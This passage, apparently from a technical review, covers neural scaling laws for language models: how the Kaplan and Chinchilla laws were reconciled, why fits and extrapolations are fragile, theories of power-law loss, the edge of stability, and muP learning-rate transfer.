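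*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the difference between the two laws to Kaplan's team leaving out embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors. When a model keeps its proportions as it grows, the number of parameters in its main layers grows with the cube of its width, while the number in its embeddings grows only in proportion to the width. Embeddings therefore make up a large share of small models and almost none of large ones. By the paper's formula, a 50-fold increase in total parameters, from 20 million to 1 billion, looks like a 97-fold increase if embeddings are left out. Leaving them out therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

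Pearce and Song generated artificial data from the Chinchilla formula at Kaplan's model sizes, left out the embeddings and obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five models with up to 4.6 million parameters and got 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without them. The two explanations overlap, but Pearce and Song compared their result with Kaplan's adjusted exponent and did not identify the warm-up problem. The step-by-step reproduction is better evidence that there were several causes, partly because it used about a thousand times as much compute.

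Small experiments can help predict the best size for much larger models once researchers correct these errors. With its final procedure, Porian's team fitted runs of up to about 2.6 × 10^19 operations and predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget, which was over 20,000 times larger. The prediction was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size of 70 billion parameters, although nobody has established that this size was exactly the best choice.

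### What papers leave out

Outside teams took two to four years to explain these discrepancies, partly because papers on scaling laws often omit important details. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers. Only 19 included analysis code and 17 included scores or checkpoints. Twenty-three left out how the fit was optimised, and 15 left out how parameters or training compute were counted, even though counting had been central to the Kaplan–Chinchilla dispute.

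The experiments were also small. Most papers that reported the number of data points fitted each law to fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 papers trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no agreement on how far a law can be extrapolated. According to Lourie and colleagues, the survey also found that laws fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable.

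### Fits to very small models

Lourie's team blames this unreliability on poor tuning. As the previous section described, they could see no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit, but with 256 they obtained an accurate scaling law.

They drew values for seven settings at random, including learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and trained on a filtered collection of educational web pages. In the main experiment, they tried 826 to 934 combinations at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters, and fitted the law to these runs. They used models of 67 and 134 million parameters to make decisions about the method. They kept the 268-million-parameter models, which were eight times the size of the largest models in the fit, for the final test.

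With enough tuning, the law appeared regardless of the other choices, which affected only its accuracy. Choosing the best settings separately for each amount of data halved the squared error on the largest models. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the error by 98%. This is consistent with Porian's finding that learning-rate decay barely matters, because that finding was about how to divide compute, while Lourie's team was predicting the loss itself.

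Lourie's team tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable scaling law from each, even though the final layer accounts for over 90% of the parameters they counted in their smallest model. But a formula can fit losses well under a poor definition of size and still lead researchers to choose the wrong model size. Researchers dividing a compute budget should therefore count everything that uses compute.

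Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rare and because more of the settings matter. Lourie's team estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, roughly the number of independent directions in which changing the settings noticeably affects the loss near its minimum. As models grew, γ fell towards one. With M random trials, the expected gap between the best run and the true minimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many trials if γ is 4, but 1.4 times as many if γ is 1. The team suggests using this relationship to decide how many runs to do at each model size, but has not yet tested such a plan.

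This work contradicts the survey on one point by showing that models far below 100 million parameters can produce an accurate law. It also makes the complaints about missing details more serious, because if tuning can decide whether a law appears at all, readers cannot judge a small-scale study that does not report how it tuned its models. How far laws extrapolate remains unsettled, since an accurate prediction at eight times the size, on one dataset, is weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger.

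### Why long extrapolations are fragile

The uncertainty in irreducible loss that made Lourie's long extrapolations diverge also appears in fits to the DeepMind runs. The original fit put the irreducible loss at 1.69. The refit by Besiroglu's team put it at 1.82 with five outlying runs excluded, and at 1.89 with them included. Another refit, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), used only the 217 runs below 10^21 operations and gave 1.91, or 1.89 if the program compared logarithms of the losses. The data exponent β rises with these estimates, from 0.28 in the original fit to 0.46 in the fit with the highest irreducible loss. Over the range that researchers have measured, a curve with a high irreducible loss and a high β can look almost the same as one with a lower irreducible loss and a lower β, and researchers could distinguish them only with runs whose losses are much closer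 to the irreducible loss.

The formula itself may also be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best loss at each budget did not follow a perfectly straight line on logarithmic axes, so the smallest and largest runs gave different predictions. They warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. Their formula, known as the Chinchilla formula, also assumes that limits on parameters and data add to the loss independently, whereas Kaplan's formula lets the two interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both. Fitted to a full grid of runs from an earlier study, its formula had a far-extrapolation error only slightly lower than that of the Chinchilla formula (2.3 against 2.5). With an L-shaped subset of the grid, the errors were 1.6 and 9.8. The choice of formula therefore matters most when researchers leave out combinations of size and data to save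 money.

### When a small comparison picks the wrong winner

Comparing two designs may seem easier than predicting an exact loss, since some errors affect both equally. But the ranking can change with size. Suppose two designs approach the same irreducible loss, with the remaining loss falling as k₁C^(−g₁) for one and k₂C^(−g₂) for the other. If the second design starts out worse but improves faster, the curves cross at

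C = (k₂/k₁)^(1/(g₂−g₁))

where C is measured as a multiple of the starting budget. If the second design's remaining loss starts 5% higher and its exponent is larger by 0.01, it takes the lead at about 130 times the starting budget. If the difference in exponents is only 0.005, it must wait until about 17,000 times. For comparison, the standard errors on α and β in Besiroglu's refit were each about 0.02. A small study can therefore show that one design is improving faster and still have little idea when, or whether, it will take the lead.

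Some of Porian's changes to training show how the ranking of such changes can reverse with scale. At small compute budgets, a shorter warm-up and better-tuned settings each reduced the loss by up to 0.5, but at larger budgets they barely helped. Learning-rate decay became more useful as compute grew. A developer who tested these changes only on small models could therefore prioritize the ones that help least at full size.

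Unequal tuning can also make the worse design look better. Lourie's team examined this by comparing two transformer designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which place the layers that stabilise activations before or after each block's main computation. An influential 2019 study had favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation with plenty of data, and researchers settled on pre-norm only after theoretical work in 2020. For a fair comparison, Lourie's team tried about 510 combinations of settings for post-norm at 4 and 34 million parameters, compared with 128 for pre-norm. Even then, post-norm had fewer good settings, and many of its larger runs still clustered around a poor loss. The whole comparison used about as much compute as a handful of runs at a billion parameters.

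Pre-norm had the lower loss at the sizes tested, although its lead in the extrapolation depended on assuming a shared irreducible loss. The team had good reason to trust the measured range more than the extrapolation, but it also knew the accepted answer in advance. A stronger test would apply the method to an open question and then check the result on a large model.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example of gains that depend on scale. Chen's team added layers partway through training, so that the model uses less compute on early learning and ends up deeper. After tuning each design separately, they calculated that a standard transformer would need 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss at 10^20 operations, and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10^21. Researchers have generally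 assumed that a better architecture lowers the loss curve without making it steeper, which would mean that it saves the same proportion of compute at every size. Here the advantage shrinks as compute decreases, so a small enough test could miss most of it.

The team checked the trend by training a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the largest compute used in the fit, and its loss fell on the predicted curve. The model also matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks while using about 20 times less compute. The new design accounts for only a factor of 1.8, so most of that reduction must come from other improvements since 2020. Chen and colleagues project that the design's advantage will grow to 2.7 times at 10^25 operations. Because this is over 8,000 times the compute of their largest test, a small error in either exponent could change the projection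 considerably.

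## Theories of why loss follows a power law

Whether a curve fitted to trained models also describes larger ones depends on what produces the curve. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to physical laws, and in both cases the formula alone does not show where it stops applying. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, explains why halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, and also why this fails in a dense gas, where the size and mutual attraction of the molecules matter. A theory of scaling laws could likewise let developers predict when the loss curve will bend. It could also determine the exponents, which would remove much of the freedom that made the long extrapolations in the previous section diverge.

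Theorists offer two main kinds of explanation. In the first, loss follows a power law because something in the data does, so the exponents depend on the data. In the second, power laws come from the way networks store and learn information, and the exponents are nearly the same for any ordinary text. The two kinds can give very different forecasts. A data-based theory described below predicts an exponent of 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, so 1,000 times as much text would reduce the part of the loss due to limited data to 38% of its original value. A theory of the second kind predicts an exponent of one third, which would reduce it to 10%.

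### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that networks learn pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, that a network either has or lacks. A quantum might be a single fact or a method for adding numbers. In their model, networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the share of predictions that need the k-th most common quantum follows a power law, proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

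Suppose that each prediction needs one quantum, and that learning any quantum lowers the loss on its predictions by the same amount. After a network has learned n quanta, its loss above the irreducible part E is proportional to the combined frequency of the rest:

L − E ∝ Σ_(k>n) k^(−(α+1)) ≈ n^(−α)/α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the loss falls as N^(−α). If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the rarest quantum it can learn from D tokens has a frequency proportional to 1/D, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

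Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Each subtask was to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, but at different times, so the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly, roughly following the predicted exponents of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data and steps. Sudden gains can therefore add up to a smooth scaling law, at least when the data have this structure.

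The evidence from language is much weaker. The team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those with similar gradients, since similar gradients suggest that the model used the same parameters to predict them. Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a numerical sequence. A plot of group size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of −(α+1). Loss across six Pythia models gave α = 0.083, so the expected slope was −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But that value of α was fitted to the whole loss, including the irreducible part. Fits that separate out the irreducible part, such as the Chinchilla refit, give an α of about 0.35 and an expected slope of −1.35, which is also within the margin. The measurement is too imprecise to distinguish between these two values of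 α, so it provides little support for either.

Most tokens also did not behave like the subtasks. Their loss usually improved at several model sizes rather than dropping once, so each token would have to depend on several quanta. Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

The relationship between the exponents is easier to check. If the parameter exponent is α, the data exponent should be α/(α+1), which is always smaller. Kaplan's team measured 0.076 for parameters, which implies 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. The Chinchilla refit has 0.35 for parameters, which implies 0.26 for data, but its data exponent is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, acknowledges that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The quantization model also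 implies that the best model size grows with compute as C^(1/(α+2)), or about C^0.43 when α is 0.35, whereas most of the corrected estimates in the previous section are close to C^0.5.

An older account, by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, relates the exponent to geometry. Although an input may consist of thousands of numbers, real data may lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions. Suppose a network approximates a smooth function by dividing a d-dimensional surface into cells, and the number of cells is proportional to the number of parameters. Halving the width of the cells then takes 2^d times as many parameters, so the exponent is inversely proportional to d, and the error falls slowly when d is large. This is hard to test on language models because nobody has a reliable independent measurement of d for text.

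### Exponents from the statistics of text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) base their prediction on two measurable quantities. The first is how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context grows. They assume that the remaining uncertainty, given the previous n tokens, falls towards its limit as n^(−h). The second is the strength of the correlation between tokens n positions apart, which falls as n^(−r).

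A model can learn to use a distant token only if the training text contains enough evidence that it matters. With D tokens of text, random variation in the measured correlations is about D^(−1/2). The correlation at distance n stands out from this noise only if n^(−r) is larger, so the longest usable distance grows as D^(1/(2r)). If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its remaining loss depends on the context it cannot yet use:

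L − E ∝ D^(−h/(2r))

For TinyStories, a set of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the team measured h = 0.325 and r = 0.88. These values imply that doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 times as much text, and that the loss exponent should be 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the values were 0.265 and 0.94, which give a predicted exponent of 0.141. The team then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers on increasing amounts of text, with data as the limiting factor. The models' losses fell at close to the predicted rates. The theory also predicts how to rescale the loss curves for different context lengths so that they coincide. The rescaled curves did coincide, which is a more demanding test than matching one slope.

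The team did not adjust any constants to fit the loss curves, but the prediction still depends partly on trained models. The team could not measure h by counting long sequences, which are too varied, so it estimated h from the losses of its best models. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that h is a property of the text.

In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) raise a more serious objection, that the data analysis ignores irreducible loss. This can make an exponent look much too small. Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.82 and the reducible loss falls from 0.6 to 0.3 when the data increase eightfold, a true exponent of one third. The total loss falls only from 2.42 to 2.12, which looks like an exponent of 0.06. If the omission lowers both h and the measured loss exponent, the two could still agree while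 understating how fast the reducible loss falls.

The experiments also covered usable distances of only a few tens of tokens, while current models can have contexts of over 100,000 tokens. In the Wikipedia text, the correlations decayed at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues used the rate for shorter distances. If their theory is right, the loss exponent should change when a model has enough data to learn from longer distances, and the loss curve should flatten when the usable distance reaches the model's maximum context.

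### Superposition and model width

Theories in which the exponents do not depend on the data start from the limited room inside a network. A vector with three numbers can hold three features in perpendicular directions. If a network has to represent six, some of the directions must overlap, and reading one feature then picks up part of another. Elhage and colleagues named this superposition and studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector and tries to recover the list:

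h = Wᵀx and y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Here h is the short vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W is the direction assigned to one feature. When features are rarely active, two with overlapping directions are seldom active together, and a negative bias b can suppress small amounts of interference. The trained networks therefore represented more features than they had dimensions. For example, five features fit into two dimensions, with their directions forming a pentagon.

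Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a version of this network to study how loss depends on width m, the length of the short vector. They varied superposition by changing weight decay, a training rule that normally pulls weights towards zero. With strong decay, the network represented only about m features. With negative decay, which pushed each row of W towards a length of one, it represented nearly all the features.

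Under weak superposition, the network keeps roughly the m most common features and loses the rest. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−s), with s greater than 1, the loss falls as m^(−(s−1)). The loss is the same sum over unlearned items as in the quantization model, and it follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference between features, which depends on their squared overlaps. The squared overlaps of a random unit vector in m dimensions with m perpendicular directions add up to one, so they average 1/m, and the loss should also fall as 1/m. In the experiments it did when feature frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as a power law that was not too steep. For a power law with exponent s, the loss exponent was approximately the larger of 1 and 2(s−1), so it depended on the data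 again when s exceeded about 1.5. Liu and colleagues found this rule by observation and could not derive where the change occurs.

They then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Token frequencies had an s close to 1, in the range where the theory predicts 1/m. Overlaps between token directions in the final matrix fell roughly as 1/m, and the loss fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to 1 but more than two standard errors below it. Larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

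In their September 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues caution that these measurements do not identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network. The overlaps were measured only in the final matrix, and only under the assumption that tokens are the features. They treat the matching exponent as a reason to test whether interference predicts changes in loss.

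### Why training time might give one third

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a mechanism for the effect of longer training on loss. A language model turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. To give one token a probability near 1, the model must make that token's logit much larger than the others, so the logits have to grow during training.

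Let s now stand for the typical size of the logits. When s is large, most predictions are already settled, and the remaining loss comes from inputs where the two leading options are nearly tied. The share of inputs this close to a tie is proportional to 1/s, so the loss is too. The gradient is then proportional to 1/s². If τ is training time, measured by adding up the learning rate over all steps, then

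ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Training eight times as long therefore doubles the logits and halves this part of the loss. The derivation requires sharply peaked target distributions and a model that is still far from matching them. Once the model gets close, the loss should fall faster than a power law. In experiments with a one-layer network, the exponent of one third appeared when the targets were peaked, even when the researchers gave the data a power-law structure. Flatter targets led to much faster convergence.

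Loss in the Pythia and OLMo models followed the predicted curve, but the output logits did not. In Pythia, the logits grew at about the predicted rate and then stopped growing, while the loss kept falling with an exponent close to one third. The researchers suggested that weight decay had stopped the growth and that the weights were improving by changing direction instead of growing.

Seven months later, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore placed the likely source in the attention heads instead, which also use softmax to decide how much information to take from each position. They showed in toy networks that a softmax anywhere in the network can produce the same exponent if it has to become sharply peaked. In Pythia-12B, logits in some attention heads kept growing at about the predicted rate late in training. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model to copy another model's output logits directly,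 which removes the output softmax from the training objective. The student's output logits stopped growing, but those in some attention heads kept growing, and the end of the loss curve still had an exponent of about one third. This is good evidence that the output softmax is not the only cause. It also supports the survey's caution, because the same exponent had fitted two different explanations of where the bottleneck lies.

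Superposition might also affect how loss falls with training time. Using a toy model, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, found that the exponent depended on the data without superposition but was about 1 regardless of the data with it. This is three times the value seen in language models, so an exponent that is independent of the data in a toy model doesn't necessarily match the one in language models.

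### Combining time, width and depth

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combined these ideas in June 2026. They argue that current language models belong to a single class with fixed exponents, and that changes to data or architecture affect only the coefficients:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

The depth term in the loss is based on evidence that layers make similar, gradual changes to the residual stream. If each layer makes partly independent errors, averaging over ℓ layers reduces the squared error in proportion to 1/ℓ. If the layers were instead small steps of one smooth process, the toy analysis predicts that the loss would fall as 1/ℓ³.

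A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For any parameter count N, the loss is lowest when width and depth are in a fixed ratio, so each grows as N^(1/3) and their combined contribution to the loss falls as N^(−1/3). When the learning rate and batch size are constant, training time is proportional to the number of tokens, and the formula becomes the Chinchilla formula with both exponents equal to one third. For a compute budget C, the best parameter and token counts then both grow as C^(1/2), and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much compute.

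Liu and Gore compared this with three sets of models: Pythia, the Chinchilla runs recovered by Besiroglu's team, and Farseer. The table shows their results when they let the exponents vary.

| Exponent | Predicted | Pythia | Chinchilla runs | Farseer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time or tokens | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Width | 1 | – | 0.87 ± 0.06 | – |
| Depth | 1 | – | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – |
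| Parameters | 0.33 | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The evidence is strongest for training time. The Pythia models alone provide very little evidence about width and depth. Liu and Gore left out the two smallest models, set both exponents to 1 beforehand, and fitted three constants to the remaining six models. They acknowledge that the range of sizes is too limited for a firm conclusion. The Farseer data cannot separate the effects of width and depth because the two always grow in proportion. The remaining evidence comes from the Chinchilla runs, where the width exponent is about two standard errors below 1 and the depth exponent is uncertain. Farseer's parameter exponent is about three standard errors below one third, although the stated errors may be too small.

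The fits also exclude 10 of the 245 Chinchilla runs and 80 of the 404 Farseer runs that do not follow the curve, on the grounds that those models were undertrained. The best loss at each compute budget C fell very nearly as C^(−1/6), but these losses came from fits that already assumed exponents of one third, so this is not an independent check.

Fixing the exponents does make the irreducible loss look more certain. The Chinchilla fits in the previous section put it between 1.69 and 1.91, whereas Liu and Gore get 1.785 ± 0.006 with separate width and depth terms and 1.762 ± 0.003 with a single term for parameters. Their two estimates differ by several times the stated errors, which do not account for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

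Even if the exponents are universal, developers need to measure the coefficients. The best number of tokens per parameter is (c_D/c_N)³, where c_D and c_N are the coefficients for data and parameters, so a 10% error in their ratio changes this number by about a third. Liu and Gore estimate 60 ± 38 tokens per parameter for Pythia, 36 for the Chinchilla runs and 21 for Farseer. Their simpler fit to the Chinchilla runs implies about 24.

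Most of the work behind this theory comes from overlapping teams that include Jeff Gore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Another team has analysed the single-softmax case more rigorously, but did not test it on language models.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would change the text but keep the architecture and training procedure the same. Data-based theories predict that the exponent will change, while Liu and Gore predict that, for a wide range of data, only the coefficients will. Cagnetta's two datasets are a start, but their predicted exponents differ by only about 1.6 standard errors. Artificial languages would allow larger differences, because researchers can set h and r separately. The runs would have to be long enough to estimate the irreducible loss, or the measured exponents would be open to the same objection as before.

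Liu and Gore argue that the number of steps, rather than the supply of new text, limits training, provided the text is good and varied enough. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the amount of distinct text also sets a limit, because reading the same text again does not reveal weaker correlations. Researchers could test this disagreement by training two models for the same number of steps, one on new text throughout and the other on repeated text, and checking whether their losses diverge as Cagnetta's theory predicts.

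Changing the architecture could also help test these theories. If peaked softmax functions cause the exponent of one third, a network without them should improve faster on the same text. Cagnetta and colleagues instead suggest that the data sets the exponent and that many deep architectures share it, possibly including some without attention. To test the superposition account, researchers would need to vary width at a fixed depth and check whether measured interference predicts the change in loss.

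Each kind of theory could be right at a different stage of training. Liu and Gore suggest that the exponent depends on the data early on, when a model's predictions are still fairly flat, and approaches one third once they become peaked. The exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta's team derived would then describe the early stage. In that case, a developer who extrapolates from short runs would underestimate how much a large model gains from further training, even if the small models were well tuned and the curve fit them closely.

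## Measurements of training dynamics and the transfer of training settings

A scaling law describes the loss that well-tuned models reach, which means researchers must first find good training settings. A full search on a large model would be too expensive, so engineers often search on a small model and use the same settings on the large one. The learning rate is the hardest setting to transfer because its best value depends on how the loss curves around the current weights, and that curvature changes during training.

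### The largest stable learning rate

Close to any set of weights, a quadratic function approximates the loss. The simplest case has one weight x and a loss of ½ax², where a is the curvature. The gradient is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηa·x(t) = (1 − ηa)·x(t)

The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which for positive a means a < 2/η. Suppose a loss has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in another. With a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the error in the steep direction by −0.8, so the weights jump across the minimum but land closer each time. With a learning rate of 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and ten steps make the error about six times larger. The shallow direction would converge at either rate, so the steepest direction limits the learning rate. In a real network, the curvature in the steepest direction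 is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Researchers call this eigenvalue the sharpness.

Standard theory assumes that the sharpness stays below 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured it in networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, where every step uses the whole training set. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it nearly always kept rising, which they called progressive sharpening. Once it reached 2/η, it stopped rising and hovered at or just above that value. In this regime, which they named the edge of stability, the loss went up and down from step to step but still fell over longer periods. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new threshold of 300.

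When Cohen and colleagues trained an image classifier with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. Any learning rate low enough to stay stable throughout would have needed at least 16,622 steps. A learning rate of 0.16, for which the stability threshold is a sharpness of only 12.5, finished training in 329 steps.

### Why training does not diverge

On a quadratic, exceeding the threshold would be fatal. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, described a feedback loop that rescues real networks. Suppose the weights oscillate around a point w̄ along the steepest direction u, with displacement x. If S is the sharpness, the gradient at the displaced point is approximately

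∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The term xSu causes the oscillation. The term ½x²∇S, which a quadratic approximation leaves out, moves the weights towards lower sharpness and strengthens as the oscillation grows. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the oscillation therefore grows until it pushes the sharpness back below that threshold. The oscillation then shrinks, and progressive sharpening resumes.

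Following each oscillation is difficult, especially when several directions are unstable at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, followed the average path instead. Over time x averages to zero but x² does not, so with one unstable direction the average path obeys

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillations. The team found σ² by requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η:

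σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The numerator measures how strongly ordinary training would raise the sharpness, so the oscillations are exactly large enough to cancel that rise. For a small vision transformer, the predicted path stayed close to the real one, and the formula matched the measured size of the oscillations. This is good evidence for the theory, although the derivation is informal and assumes, based on observation, that the sharpness levels off at 2/η. The theory also does not explain why progressive sharpening occurs.

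Both accounts deal with full-batch training, but language models train on small random batches. Many of the 2021 experiments used only 5,000 images, and the one language model was a transformer trained on WikiText-2, a small dataset. With small batches, the sharpness did not settle at a value the team could predict from the settings. It also rose less in wider networks, which gave some reason to doubt that the effect would matter in large models.

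### The edge of stability in language models

Calculating the sharpness of a large model directly takes a lot of computation, and common training software lacks some of the second derivatives required. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead found the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. Dividing 2 by this rate gives a substitute for the sharpness, and finding the rate takes only five or six evaluations of the loss.

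Kalra's team applied the measure to checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The value fell early and then rose for the rest of training, so progressive sharpening does occur at that size. But the learning rate was falling for most of the run, which also raised the stability threshold, and the checkpoints do not show whether the model was at the edge of stability. The team saw sharpness level off at the threshold only in smaller models trained at a constant learning rate.

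The measure may also help researchers choose training data. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter model, the team calculated how large a step on a mixture of mathematics and ordinary pretraining text could be before it damaged performance on either. By this calculation, the best mixture was about 70% pretraining text. In actual training runs, about 60% gave the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge.

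Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested directly whether language models with 43 to 787 million parameters were at the edge of stability, using over 3,000 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at various learning rates. If the simulation diverged at rates just above the one used in training, the model was at the edge. They first corrected for directions in which the loss curves downwards, because a quadratic has no minimum there and the simulation would diverge at any rate.

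Many, but not all, of the models were at the edge for at least part of training. The smallest model was there for much of training with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, but only in the early phase with batches of 256. Models could also leave the edge when the learning rate dropped, and after a large enough drop they did not return. With a peak learning rate of 0.04, about ten times what the simulation could tolerate, the model finished with a higher loss. The phenomenon therefore carries over from small image classifiers to language models, but a researcher who used small batches could miss it.

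### Lazy and rich training

How much a network's curvature changes depends on how much its internal representations change. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear approximation around its starting point. Its representations stay nearly fixed, and training only changes how the network combines them. In rich training, the representations adapt to the data. Cohen and colleagues note that under one common scaling, training an infinitely wide network is lazy enough that its Hessian does not change, so no sharpening occurs.

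A tiny network used in *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows how the choice of scaling decides between the two. It takes one number x, multiplies it by n input weights U to form an internal representation Ux, and combines these with n output weights V:

f(x) = VᵀUx

Under standard scaling, the entries of U start with a typical size of 1 and those of V with a typical size of 1/√n, which keeps the initial output at a reasonable size. One training step adds ηθU to V and ηθV to U, where θ depends on the error. The main change in the output is then ηθUᵀUx. UᵀU is about n because it is a sum of n squares, each with a typical size of 1. At a fixed learning rate η, the change therefore grows in proportion to the width n.

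Dividing the learning rate by n keeps the change in the output to a sensible size, but each entry of U then changes by only about θ/n^(3/2). At a width of 8,192, that is less than two millionths of θ, so the representation is effectively frozen and training is lazy.

The maximal update parametrisation, or muP, avoids both problems by starting the entries of V at a size of 1/n and using a learning rate proportional to 1/n for V and to n for U. The entries of U then change by about θ and the output by a similar amount, whatever the width. Training therefore stays rich as the network gets wider, and a learning rate that suits a narrow network has a similar effect in a wide one.

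### Tuning a small model in place of a large one

Transformers are usually trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient, so the rules differ from those in the example. The table gives Yang and colleagues' rules for adjusting the training settings when the width is multiplied by k.

| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, muP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, muP |
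|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden | ÷ k | ÷ k | unchanged | ÷ k |
| Output | ÷ k | ÷ k² | unchanged | ÷ k |

In a transformer, muP also divides attention scores by the head dimension instead of its square root. An engineer tunes a base learning rate on a narrow model, then uses the table to convert it for a wide one. As the width of a simple image classifier grew from 256 to 8,192, the best base rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten under standard scaling but stayed the same under muP.

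Their largest demonstration was a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They tuned a model with about 40 million parameters and copied its settings to the large one. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. This comparison is flawed, because the rerun used lower numerical precision and, by mistake, a different type of attention. A translation experiment isolates the benefit better. With the compute needed for five trials on a 40-million-parameter model, the team could run 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Over repeated searches, the median translation score was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 without it, and the lower quartile was 35.27 with transfer and 33.62 without it. Trials that use little compute are especially useful because small models need so much tuning,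 as Lourie and colleagues found.

Yang's team expected the method to fail for settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, because these depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The best initial scale of the weights transferred poorly between models of different depths. For transfer to work, the small model also needed a width of at least around 256 and at least 5,000 training steps.

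### Why transfer works at practical widths

Infinite-width theory supports muP but does not fully explain why a small model's best learning rate transfers to a large one, as Yang and colleagues pointed out themselves. The small model has to be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's, yet its loss must still be much worse, or there would be no reason to train the large one. Some quantities must therefore converge with width much sooner than others. The Discretization Hypothesis, under which both models approximate the same infinite network, does not explain why.

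Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, found that under muP the sharpness follows nearly the same course at different widths, even as the gap between their losses grows. Since sharpness limits how large the learning rate can be, this may help explain why the best rate stays about the same across widths.

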